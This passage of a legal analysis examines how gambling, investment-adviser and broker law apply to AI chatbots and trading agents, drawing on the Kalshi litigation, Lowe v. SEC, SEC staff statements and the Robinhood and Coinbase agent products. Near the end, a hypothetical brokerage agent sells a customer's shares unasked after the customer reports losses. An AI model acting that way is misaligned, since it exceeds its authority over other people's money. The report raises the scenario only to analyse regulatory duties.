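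| Ninth Circuit (Nevada) | August 28, 2026 | Probably not | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (Ohio, Tennessee) | September 25, 2026 | Kalshi has not shown it | Yes, even if they are swaps |

The Sixth Circuit's alternative holding makes the classification matter less. Under that holding, a contract can be both a swap and a bet, and the exchange must satisfy both sets of rules. In the Ninth Circuit's view, a state may not regulate true swaps on a licensed exchange, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the contract meets the definition of a swap.

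All three decisions concerned preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that apply while a case continues. The Third Circuit asked only whether Kalshi had a "reasonable chance" of winning, which in that court can mean less than an even chance. Its ruling therefore supports Kalshi's position less strongly than it first appears to.

On September 2, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its dispute with Kalshi (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. The law professor Steve Vladeck described these events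 in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) and considered it only a matter of time before the Supreme Court stepped in. Kalshi now accepts that the appeals courts disagree but wants the justices to wait for a new CFTC rule (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026).

The CFTC has reversed its position on prediction markets. In 2024 it fought Kalshi in court over election contracts and proposed tighter rules. It dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president, and withdrew the proposal in February 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that represents Nevada against Kalshi. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the agency has since proposed to write its claim of exclusive jurisdiction into its regulations.

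On December 4, 2026, the CFTC also approved a final rule on contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism and similar subjects. The old regulation provided that exchanges "shall not list" such contracts, and the Ninth Circuit treated that ban as a second reason to rule against Kalshi. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), the new rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. It takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so February 2027 at the earliest.

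Once the old ban is gone, the Ninth Circuit's second reason will be much weaker. Judge Lee, who agreed with the result there, had already written that the special rule gave him pause, because it seems to let the CFTC permit some gaming contracts. But the new rule probably won't end the disagreement, because the agency cannot rewrite the statutory definition of a swap, and the Ninth Circuit held that courts owe no deference to the CFTC's reading of the law.

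Congress could settle whether event contracts are swaps by amending the definition of a swap. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may regulate sports gambling directly, and that each state may act if Congress does not. Congress has not yet amended the definition, so courts are still deciding how to interpret the 2010 wording.

### What changes with the label

For a customer, the main differences between a bet and a swap lie in the protections around it.

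| | State-licensed sportsbook | Federally licensed exchange, if state law does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | State gaming regulator | CFTC |
| Minimum age | Usually 21, including in Nevada and New Jersey | 18 on Kalshi |
| Self-exclusion | A person can join a state list, and licensed operators must turn them away | State lists do not bind the exchange, which may offer its own tools |
| Problem gambling | State rules on warnings, limits and help for addiction | No equivalent state duties |
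| Tax on the operator | A share of betting revenue goes to the state | No state gambling tax |

States also decide which events people can bet on. New Jersey told Kalshi to stop partly because the state's constitution restricts betting on college sports.

Federal supervision mostly aims to protect the market, through exchange rules against manipulation and unfair trading. According to Mayer Brown, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory in February 2026 after an exchange closed two cases that alleged trading on inside information. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that from January 29, 2027, exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts much as they report futures. These measures could help catch a referee who trades on his own game, but they do little for a customer who keeps chasing losses.

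The two systems can impose conflicting duties. An exchange must give traders "impartial access" to its markets, whereas a casino must refuse some customers for their own good. Kalshi argued that shutting out Nevada residents would breach the access rule. The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded, because other regulated companies in Nevada already use location checks.

These differences would carry over to AI products. Suppose a customer asks the brokerage agent described earlier to put $50 on the Raiders. Using software to place the bet should not change whether it is gambling, because the customer still supplies the stake and collects any winnings. The state's age limit and exclusion list apply to the account holder if the agent uses a sportsbook account, but not if it uses an exchange that is free of state law. Someone who had barred themselves from every sportsbook in New Jersey could therefore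 still tell the agent to trade contracts on the same game through such an exchange.

A chatbot that only recommends bets is harder to regulate as gambling. It takes no stake and pays no prize, so it does not meet the three-part test, and a self-excluded gambler could still ask it for tips. A state might be able to regulate its developer if, for example, a sportsbook runs the chatbot or pays for the customers it sends, since some states require marketing partners to register. Under federal law, a business that gives paid advice on trading swaps may have to register with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor, although exemptions exist, particularly for advice that is not tailored to the client. If Kalshi is right that its contracts are swaps, an app that sells personalised football picks for its exchange might need a federal registration that an ordinary betting tipster does not.

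## Investment advisers: personal advice and published opinion

US securities law treats tailored investment advice differently from advice sold to the general public. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, someone who gives paid advice about securities generally has to register and put clients' interests first, but the publisher of a genuine financial newsletter does not. A chatbot resembles both an adviser and a newsletter, because it is open to the public but writes a separate answer for each person who asks.

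### The definition

Section 202(a)(11) of the Act covers any person who, "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The advice can be direct or come "through publications or writings". The section also covers anyone who is paid to issue reports on securities as part of a regular business. The test is function-based, so a firm cannot avoid it by calling itself a coach or an educator.

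A "person" under the Act is a human being or a company. An AI model is neither, so any duty to register would fall on a company that offers the advice.

**Compensation.** SEC staff have long read this word to include almost any economic benefit, such as a commission or a single fee that covers several services. Courts do not have to agree, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Amah* (2026) shows. Evarist Amah had raised money from members of his religion for an investment programme. In June 2018 he sent them a report valuing their investments at $439,751, although the account had held only about $10,000 at the end of March. The court upheld the findings of fraud under two other securities laws, which do not require the defendant to be an adviser.

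The Advisers Act claim was harder, because the SEC had not shown that these investors paid Amah or that he expected them to. The SEC relied on fees he hoped to earn from other clients, and on its own view that an adviser to one paying client is an adviser to all of his clients. The trial judge accepted this. The appeals judges sent the question back, because the Supreme Court had held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. They did not decide what "compensation" means, and their order is not a binding precedent. The law firm K&L Gates expects that the SEC's reading may still carry some weight (*Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition*, National Law Review, 2026).

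If the SEC is right, a company that sells investment advice through the paid version of its chatbot could also owe an adviser's duties to users of the free version.

Under SEC staff guidance from 1987, people are in the business of advising if they present themselves as advisers, charge separately for advice, or give specific advice more than rarely. A general chatbot might meet only the third condition. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for financial guidance (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). That figure includes budgeting, but even a small share of that use would amount to a lot of investment advice.

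The advice must be about securities. Advice to sell a particular share counts, and SEC staff also include advice on whether to hold securities rather than other assets. Help with a budget, a mortgage or credit card debt does not count.

The Act then excludes several groups, including banks. It also excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. Software development is not one of the listed professions, so it would not help a chatbot developer to argue that share tips are incidental to a service that mostly writes emails and code. The developer would have a better chance with the publisher exclusion.

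### Lowe's newsletters

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company in the 1970s. He was convicted of crimes that included misappropriating a client's money and tampering with evidence to hide a fraud. In 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. Lowe kept publishing newsletters. The main one typically discussed the markets and recommended shares to buy, sell or hold. It had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, who could also call a telephone hotline for current information.

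The SEC sued to stop Lowe. The trial judge let him keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court ruled that he could not sell recommendations on specific securities at all, and compared him to a disbarred lawyer selling legal advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for Lowe, but they split five to three over the reason.

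Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Landreth* the month before, wrote for the majority. He accepted that the newsletters fitted the basic definition of an adviser. But the Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation", and the majority read those conditions generously:

- A publication is "bona fide" if it is genuine, which means that it offers disinterested commentary and does not promote shares the publisher owns. The condition applies to the publication, so Lowe's convictions did not matter.
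- Circulation is "general and regular" if the publisher offers the publication to the public and does not time issues to market events. Lowe had promised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, but nothing suggested that he timed them to exploit the market.

The majority concluded that Congress meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". It found it significant that the SEC had not shown any of three signs of a personal advisory relationship: control over subscribers' money, power to make decisions for their accounts, or individual exchanges with them about their investments. The exclusion's wording is form-based, since it lists kinds of publication, but after this decision it depends mainly on the relationship between writer and reader.

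Concern for free speech influenced much of this reasoning. In the 1930s the Court had struck down a law that let judges bar newspapers from publishing and another that required a permit to hand out leaflets. A rule that people must register with the government to publish opinions about shares, and can lose their registration for past crimes, looks uncomfortably similar. Because the majority assumed that Congress knew of those cases and had tried to avoid the problem, it never decided whether the Constitution protected Lowe.

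Justice White, writing for the other three justices, thought the majority had avoided the constitutional question by misreading the Act, which expressly mentions advice "through publications". He would have held that Lowe was an adviser but that banning his newsletters violated the First Amendment. White argued that the government may require a licence from someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgement based on that client's circumstances. Without that "personal nexus", he said, a licensing rule restricts speech. The two groups of justices therefore drew nearly the same distinction, the majority from the Act and White's group from the First Amendment.

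The majority and White differed over fraud. White worried about "scalping", in which a publisher buys a share, recommends it, and sells when readers push up the price. Under his reading, newsletter publishers would still have had to disclose such trades. The majority's reading exempted them from the Act's fraud provisions too, although the majority suggested that other fraud laws could fill the gap. The majority's reading is the law, but White's follows the wording of the Act more closely and would have protected readers better with little restriction on free speech.

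### Linked portfolios

Lowe printed the same newsletter for every subscriber, but a website can show each customer something different. In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered a claim against a financial website with more than 200,000 paying subscribers. Seeking Alpha published articles and rated thousands of stocks, with grades such as "Strong Buy". If subscribers linked their brokerage accounts, the site would alert them when the rating changed on a stock they owned or warn them that the stock was at high risk of performing badly. Two subscribers sued to get their fees back, arguing that the company was an unregistered adviser.

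Judge Marrero dismissed the complaint. He reasoned that the portfolio features only filtered material that any subscriber could find by looking for it or signing up for the same alerts. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the company created any article, rating or warning specifically for them. He also rejected their argument that a site updated around the clock has no "regular" circulation, because that reading would exclude almost every modern financial news organisation.

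The judge contrasted the site with Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that the SEC had penalised in 2006. Weiss sent trading instructions directly to some subscribers' brokers, who carried them out automatically. The SEC found that this gave Weiss effective discretion over those subscribers' investments. The law firm Katten considers *Lingley* reassuring for publishers with customisable features, but advises caution for auto-trading platforms and sellers of model portfolios. The decision is a limited precedent because it comes from a trial court, rests on the allegations in one complaint, and left the plaintiffs free to amend that complaint.

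Robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, clearly give personal advice. These automated services ask customers about their goals and risk tolerance, then build and manage a portfolio. Caspi, Felber and Gillis explain in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* that firms offering them must follow the same securities laws as human advisers and brokers. Critics object that a preset questionnaire can miss facts that would come out in conversation. Defenders reply that an adviser's duty depends on the service the client agreed to, and that most robo-advisers use fairly simple rules that a regulator can inspect.

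| Service | What the customer's details affect | Is the provider an adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe's newsletter | Nothing | No |
| Lowe's hotline | What the caller hears, if the caller asks for personal advice | The trial judge barred it, and Lowe did not challenge that in the Supreme Court |
| Seeking Alpha's alerts | Which general ratings and warnings reach the customer | No, on the facts alleged |
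| Weiss's auto-trading | Which accounts trade on the publisher's instructions | Yes, according to the SEC |
| Robo-adviser | The portfolio itself | Yes |

### The plain chatbot and the money coach

Of these services, the hotline may be the closest to a chatbot. A caller could hear the same opinions Lowe printed in his newsletter, but also ask what they meant for his or her own savings.

In the running example, a user tells the plain chatbot that half their savings are gone. If the chatbot replies with a few paragraphs on spreading risk, the answer is much like a page from an investment guide, and calling it personal advice would be hard to justify. A minute later, the user might paste in a list of shares and ask which to sell. If the chatbot names two and explains why they are wrong for someone with six months' rent left, the answer depends on that user's circumstances.

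The second answer is only weakly comparable to a Seeking Alpha alert, although the developer could argue that anyone who typed the same words would get roughly the same reply. Seeking Alpha's ratings existed before a subscriber linked a portfolio, and other subscribers could read them, whereas the chatbot composes its answer for one person. The developer's argument would also exempt robo-advisers, which recommend the same portfolio to everyone who gives the same questionnaire answers, and perhaps even a human adviser who consistently gives the same advice to similar clients.

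The majority's reasons for protecting newsletters also apply poorly to private chats. It saw dangers of deception and overreaching in personal communications but not in publications on an open market. Rivals and journalists can read a newsletter and check its record, but normally only the user and the company can see a chat. Yet a popular chatbot could recommend one share to far more people than Lowe ever reached, and White was most concerned about scalping when a publication had a large audience.

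The developer's best argument is free speech. If software had to be registered before it could discuss shares, developers might block general answers that people may freely read in a book. A court could interpret the Act narrowly to avoid that result, as the majority did in *Lowe*. This argument is much stronger for the paragraphs on spreading risk than for the advice to sell two named shares.

The money coach starts with more information, because it has the customer's bank data. It could still stay outside the Act by keeping to budgets and bills, which are not securities. If it regularly tells paying customers to move money from one fund to another, it probably meets every part of the definition. An SEC rule describes a very similar service. It allows some internet-only advisers to register with the SEC instead of with individual states, and it defines their service as advice that software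 generates from personal information each client supplies online. The rule concerns where an adviser registers, but it makes it hard to argue that recommendations don't count as advice when software generates them.

If one company built the coach and another supplied the model, the company that built the coach is more likely to be the adviser. It chose the financial purpose, collects the bank data and charges the customer. The model's supplier is paid for computing and may not know who the customer is.

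#### Whether a subscription pays for advice

A money coach's monthly fee clearly pays for financial help. A subscription to a general chatbot is harder to classify, because the user may want it mainly for homework or recipes. In the SEC staff's view, a single fee for several services counts as compensation if advice is one of them. A court interpreting the statute for itself might require a closer link between the fee and the advice, because the Act covers someone who advises "for compensation", not everyone who advises and has income. Without that link, a library that charges a membership fee might qualify as an adviser if its librarians discussed investments with members.

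Advertising would complicate this. If a fund company pays for each customer a free chatbot sends it, the payment is closely tied to the recommendation. The payment would also make it hard to call the chatbot's answers "disinterested", as the publisher exclusion requires.

#### "Not financial advice"

Many chatbots add a notice that their answers are not financial advice. The notice cannot determine whether the definition applies, because the definition depends on conduct. Customers cannot waive the Act's protection either, because the Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. But a notice can be evidence of the relationship the user could reasonably expect, just as StockGeneration's disclaimers were evidence of what its players expected. It is more persuasive if the product's behavior is consistent with it, for instance if the product refuses requests for advice on which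 shares to sell.

Caspi and colleagues doubt that such notices protect users much. Chatbots give personal and persuasive answers, and many people who rely on them have little investing experience and no other adviser. A user reading several paragraphs about their own savings may overlook a warning at the bottom of the screen.

### What an adviser owes

If a company is an adviser, these duties would affect how it builds and runs a chatbot:

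- Loyalty: a company could not train its chatbot to favour funds that pay it a commission.
- Care: advice must suit the client's objectives, needs and tolerance for risk. The chatbot would have to ask about these before recommending anything, and the company would need a reasonable basis for thinking its recommendations sound.
- Disclosure: an adviser must tell clients about material facts, including conflicts of interest. Registered advisers also file a public brochure that covers their fees and disciplinary history.
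- Records: registered advisers must keep written communications about their recommendations, generally for five years. That would sit awkwardly with a feature that lets users delete their chats.

An unregistered adviser also risks having to refund its fees, which is what the Seeking Alpha subscribers wanted.

When GPT-4 was new, Caspi and colleagues argued that large language models would struggle with these duties because it is hard to trace how they reach a recommendation and because they sometimes invent facts. They also thought that no identifiable company could be held liable for a general chatbot's advice. That last point seems too pessimistic, since a known company runs the service and usually collects the subscription, although it is harder to decide whether that company is an adviser.

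In July 2023 the SEC proposed an extra duty for registered brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. Critics complained that the proposal's definition of this technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. Peirce (2025), an SEC commissioner, later asked at a roundtable on AI how the agency could remain "technologically agnostic". The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It would not have applied to a chatbot developer that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

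### Chatbots move into personal finance

AI money coaches now exist. In 2026 OpenAI launched Finances in ChatGPT, which lets users connect their bank accounts through the data company Plaid, and Anthropic added a similar connection to Claude in November. Cohen reports that both companies describe their tools as read-only, meaning the tools cannot move money. Meta's Muse can pay for online purchases by credit card, but it prompts the user to approve each one.

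Shannon Reid, the president of Osaic, a firm with more than 10,000 financial advisers, told Cohen that she would never give her bank details to a "totally unregulated AI tool". Osaic competes with these products, and it is unresolved whether they fall outside the Advisers Act. Anthropic also sells Claude for Financial Advisors, a version for professionals. A registered firm that uses it still owes its clients the usual duties, even if a member of the public would get the same answer from the model.

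The SEC has not said when a chatbot's developer must register. Brian Daly, who directs its Division of Investment Management, spoke about AI to a fund industry group on February 3, 2026. He imagined a fund offering an AI agent that had learned the fund's legal documents and could answer investors' questions about fees and risks in plain English. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall, 2026) reports that Daly asked whether such a tool would count as marketing and whether it would "require registration as an investment adviser". He called these questions solvable but did not answer them. A tool that explains one fund's documents is also a much easier case than a chatbot that will discuss any share.

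Daly invited firms to propose pilot programmes or ask for no-action letters, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). In a no-action letter, SEC staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if a firm does what it has described. These letters can work as small safe harbours, but a company has to ask for one, and a developer that believes it is not an adviser may prefer not to. By October, Daly was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

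### The British boundary

In the UK, a firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) generally gives regulated investment advice only if it makes a "personal recommendation". This is a recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment that is either presented as suitable for the person receiving it or based on their circumstances. Like the EU definition of a medicine, the test can be met through presentation or substance. A chatbot that tells a user "this fund is right for you" could meet it without considering anything about them.

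A company without authorisation, such as a typical chatbot developer, faces a wider test. It may need permission to advise someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice is not personal.

Since April 2026 the UK has also had a category between general information and personal advice, called "targeted support". An authorised firm with the right permission can suggest an option to a group of customers with similar circumstances, such as people who keep large sums in cash, without assessing each customer's full finances. This suits services that sort customers into groups, but a chatbot that responds to everything a user has told it may fall outside the category.

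The FCA found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, although it comes without the usual protections (PYMNTS, *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, 2026). The Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA and released in July 2026, nevertheless proposed neither AI-specific rules nor a change to the boundary of regulated activities (Brinsa, *Advice Without an Adviser*, 2026). It considered the existing rules flexible enough. However, those rules mostly bind authorised firms, so their flexibility offers limited help to someone whose advice came from a developer that has never applied for authorisation.

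## Brokers: agents that place trades

An adviser can recommend a trade and leave the client to make it. A firm that helps customers carry out trades may be a broker, which in the United States means a separate registration and different duties. An AI agent can do both in one conversation by recommending a share and then buying it.

### The definition and the Coinbase case

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as any person "in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others" (reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 3 definitions and application*). This test is function-based, but "effecting" is vague. It clearly covers someone who buys shares on a customer's instructions. It is less clear whether it covers someone who introduces a buyer to a seller, or who writes the software they both use.

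Courts therefore weigh several factors. In *SEC v. Hansen* (1984), a federal judge in New York considered whether the person:

- works for the company that issues the securities;
- earns commissions rather than a salary;
- sells, or has sold, other issuers' securities;
- takes part in negotiations between the issuer and the investor;
- gives advice or judges the merits of the investment;
- actively looks for investors.

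Later courts have also considered whether the person handles customers' money or securities. No single factor decides the matter, but courts often give commissions a lot of weight because someone who earns money on every trade has a reason to encourage trades that customers don't need.

In *SEC v. Coinbase* (2024), Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied the definition to two of the crypto company's products. The SEC had accused Coinbase of acting as an unregistered broker, and the judge had to decide whether the SEC's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. She let the claim about the main trading platform go ahead but dismissed the claims about an app called Wallet, according to Justia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*. On the platform, Coinbase sought out investors, opened accounts for them, handled their money and crypto assets, and charged a fee for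 each trade.

Coinbase Wallet users kept control of their assets and could trade them on outside exchanges. Duane Morris' *Coinbase Effort to Dismiss SEC Suit Falls Short* (2024) explains that the app did not do the routing that brokers traditionally do, such as directing how and when to execute trades. Judge Failla did not think that comparing prices for users amounted to routing, or that taking a commission was enough to make Coinbase a broker. She also noted that the SEC had not alleged that Wallet negotiated terms, recommended investments, arranged financing, held customers' funds, processed trade documents or valued assets. The SEC dropped the whole case in February 2025, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, but SEC staff later included all six activities in a list of their own.

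### The April 2026 staff statement

That list is part of the SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), which the agency's Division of Trading and Markets issued on April 13. It concerns "covered user interfaces", which are websites, browser extensions and apps that help people make trades in crypto asset securities on a blockchain. The user must initiate the trade and use a self-custodial wallet, meaning neither the wallet's provider nor the interface's provider has access to the private key that authorises transfers.

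Suppose a user wants to buy ten tokenised shares for no more than $50 each. The user enters those terms, and the interface shows possible routes for the trade, with prices and network fees. It then converts the user's choice into code that the blockchain can read. The user signs the code with their private key and sends it. The interface never holds the money and cannot complete the trade alone.

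SEC staff will not object if the provider of such an interface operates without registering as a broker, as long as it meets these conditions:

- Users can change any default settings, such as the maximum network fee, and the provider offers educational material to help them choose.
- The provider may advertise the interface but does not solicit specific trades.
- If the interface shows only one route, users can ask to see any others. If it shows several, users can sort them by objective factors such as price or speed. The interface does not describe any route as the "best price" or "most reliable".
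- The software follows objective parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance and that others can verify independently. Apart from the functions in the statement, it exercises no discretion over trades or market information.
- If the interface connects to a trading venue that the provider or an affiliate runs, the provider discloses this and connects on the same terms as unrelated interfaces.
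- The provider has policies for vetting venues and for reviewing default settings.
- The provider discloses its fees, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity policies and other material facts, and states prominently that it is not registered with the SEC for this activity.
- The provider's only compensation for the interface is a fixed charge to the user.

The fixed charge can be a flat amount or a percentage of each trade, but it cannot vary with the product, route, venue or counterparty. At 0.5 percent, a $1,000 trade would cost $5 whichever token the user bought. The condition also rules out payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays a broker to send it customers' orders. The provider therefore has little reason to steer users towards a particular token or venue, but it still has a reason to encourage frequent trading, which is the traditional objection to commissions. The law firm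 Dechert called the change meaningful but temporary. It compared these providers to introducing brokers, which bring in customers and pass their orders to another firm.

The staff also withhold their assurance from any provider that engages in, or presents itself as engaging in, any of nine activities, which range from giving advice to routing orders. Such a provider is not automatically a broker, but its status depends on the ordinary definition and the courts' factors.

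The result is a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protects those who meet them. The staff based it almost entirely on functions: who controls the trade, what the software does and how the provider earns money. A provider gains nothing by calling its product a "wallet" or an "assistant". Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that the existing categories are hard to apply partly because the law separates brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies, while a single piece of software can now route, execute and settle a trade within seconds.

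The outer limit of the safe harbour depends more on form. The safe harbour covers a tokenised share in a company but not an ordinary share in the same company, even if an app displays both on the same screen. Self-custody clearly protects customers, because a provider without the key cannot steal their assets. The restriction to crypto is harder to explain by risk to customers, although it does limit the size of the experiment.

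The safe harbour is also weaker than a statutory one. The SEC's commissioners neither approved nor disapproved the statement, and it has no legal force, so a court could still decide that a provider meeting every condition is a broker. Unless the commissioners act sooner, the statement will lapse on April 13, 2031.

SIFMA, a trade group for brokers, banks and asset managers, raised concerns about the staff statement in a comment letter of June 16, *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026). It called the statement a major change in how the SEC interprets "broker". It thought firms would struggle to tell which combination of activities now requires registration, and asked for formal rulemaking with public comment. It also warned that unregistered providers would operate outside the SEC's usual surveillance, so the agency might learn about harm only after it had happened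 and might be unable to judge whether the policy had worked.

SIFMA's members have a commercial interest here, since many of them pay for a registration that these new competitors can avoid. But the surveillance point is a good one, because the staff said only that keeping records "may be helpful" to providers and did not require them to tell the SEC that they are relying on the statement.

The main reply to SIFMA's procedural objection is that the statement is temporary, and the staff called it an "interim step" from the start. Commissioner Hester Peirce said the same day that a more permanent solution was needed, according to McDermott's *SEC broker-dealer registration for crypto interfaces*. Before SIFMA wrote, Atkins also said that the SEC should give more thought to the broker definition, perhaps through rulemaking with public comment. None of this addresses the lack of surveillance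 in the meantime, which could last five years.

### Robinhood and Coinbase

AI agents that trade ordinary shares are already on the market. On May 27, 2026, the US brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents (Robinhood, 2026). A customer links an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a separate account and funds that account. The agent can read information from all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

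One sample instruction in the overview is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day, which leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the agent to choose the investments within the customer's theme.

Robinhood's terms treat both instructions the same way. The account is "self-directed", and Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". It says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders the agents place. Yet the same disclosures describe the product as a way to "automate investment decisions". The announcement also promised that if a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support team can review what the customer asked the agent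 to do and what the agent did. Such a review is not supervision, but it is in some tension with Robinhood's claim that it does not monitor the agents.

"Recommend" may be the most important word in the disclaimer, because the SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker that recommends a trade to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest. If someone else's agent made the recommendation, Robinhood can argue that the rule does not apply.

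That argument is weaker for the agents Robinhood has since added to its own app. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers choose a model, and the agent comes ready to scan the market, review their holdings and trade. Customers approve each trade unless they turn off that requirement. Robinhood builds most of the wrapper, so the agent is harder to describe as a third party's tool.

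Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* suggests how the company might respond. It covers employees who tested an early version, and customers' terms may differ. Robinhood accepted that it provided the tools, skills and interface, but attributed the agent's output to the outside company that supplied the language model. It also told testers that the agent was not an investment adviser. If that reasoning were sound, hardly any company that builds on another firm's model would be responsible for its product's advice.

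Coinbase took a different approach with its in-app agent, Coinbase Advisor, which it advertises as an "AI-powered, SEC-registered advisor". The customer sets goals and risk preferences, the agent recommends a portfolio, and the customer must approve every action. The registered company is Coinbase Advisors, LLC. In its *Form CRS* (2026), a short disclosure for ordinary investors, the company accepts a duty to act in clients' best interest and promises to review the language model's output periodically. It does not monitor clients' accounts. It describes its service as advice rather than brokerage, and affiliated companies may carry out the trades.

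| | Robinhood Agentic Trading, with an outside agent | Coinbase Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the agent? | A company the customer chooses | Coinbase |
| Can it propose a portfolio? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it trade without approval of each order? | Yes, if the customer allows it | No |
| How does the company describe the service? | A self-directed brokerage account | Investment advice |
| Does the company accept a best-interest duty for the agent's suggestions? | No | Yes |

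If a Robinhood customer chooses to approve each trade, Robinhood's product works much like Coinbase's, with the AI proposing trades and the customer agreeing to them. Yet Robinhood's product, the more autonomous of the two, comes with fewer promises about the quality of its suggestions. Coinbase's decision to register weakens any argument that an adviser's duties are unworkable for a product built on a language model. It does not prove that competitors must register too, since a company might register partly because "SEC-registered" sounds reassuring.

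Coinbase also offers an alternative similar to Robinhood's. Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, lets customers connect an outside agent to their Coinbase account and have it trade within limits they set, according to Coinbase. A customer who wants to rebalance a portfolio could therefore ask either Claude or Coinbase Advisor, but only Coinbase Advisor comes with a registered adviser. If the agent trades only Bitcoin, which the SEC does not regard as a security, the Exchange Act's broker rules do not apply.

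Registered firms can still have conflicts of interest. Coinbase Advisors charges no advisory fee, but it may share in the revenue that affiliates earn from its clients' trades. One affiliate, a registered broker, receives payment for routing orders and has an incentive to choose the firms that pay it more, according to Coinbase Capital Markets' *Form CRS*. A registered broker can accept such payments, unlike a provider relying on the April staff statement, but it must disclose the conflict and still seek the best available terms for the customer.

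### The questions from Congress

On June 23, 2026, House Democrats Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led six colleagues in sending Atkins 13 questions about AI agents that trade for ordinary investors (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). The letter repeats Robinhood's disclaimer almost word for word without naming the company (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The lawmakers also asked about limits on order size, agents that act on invented information, and the danger that many similar agents will sell at once.

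Three of the questions concern classification:

- Question 6: does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce any of the broker's own duties, such as supervision, record-keeping and best execution?
- Question 7: when must an AI agent or its developer register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or "associated person", a term that covers people who work for a broker?
- Question 8: must the agent, or whoever provides or controls it, act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts, keep records and protect customer information?

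Existing law partly answers these questions. On question 6, a broker cannot contract out of its duties, because the Exchange Act, like the Advisers Act, voids such waivers. But some duties arise only in certain circumstances. Regulation Best Interest, for example, applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. On question 7, only a "person" can be required to register, as with advisers, so the duty to register could fall on the developer but not on the software. The answer to question 8 depends largely on question 7, because most of these duties follow from being a broker or an adviser.

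The lawmakers asked for a reply by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported no public response as of August 13, and none appears to have emerged since. The closest thing to an answer came before the letter, in a May speech in which Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". As elmerdata.ai points out, this works when a broker builds its own agent. It is much less helpful when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them, because any of the three could have deployed it.

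### The brokerage agent and the nine activities

The brokerage agent in the running example places orders in ordinary shares, and the April staff statement covers only crypto asset securities, so the statement cannot protect the agent's developer. But the nine activities it excludes are a recent guide to what SEC staff associate with brokers, and they can be applied by analogy. Suppose an independent developer runs the agent and a registered broker holds the account. The customer has just told the agent that half their savings are gone, and the agent is about to sell their remaining shares.

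1. Negotiating terms: probably not. The agent submits an order and accepts the market price. It would be different if the agent bargained with a buyer over a large block of shares.
2. Soliciting specific trades: it depends on who raises the idea. An agent that carries out a request to sell has solicited nothing, but one that sends an alert urging the customer to sell has.
3. Making recommendations or giving advice: yes. The customer did not ask to sell anything, so the agent has made its own judgement about what suits them. If it sells without asking, it has gone further than an adviser who only makes a suggestion.
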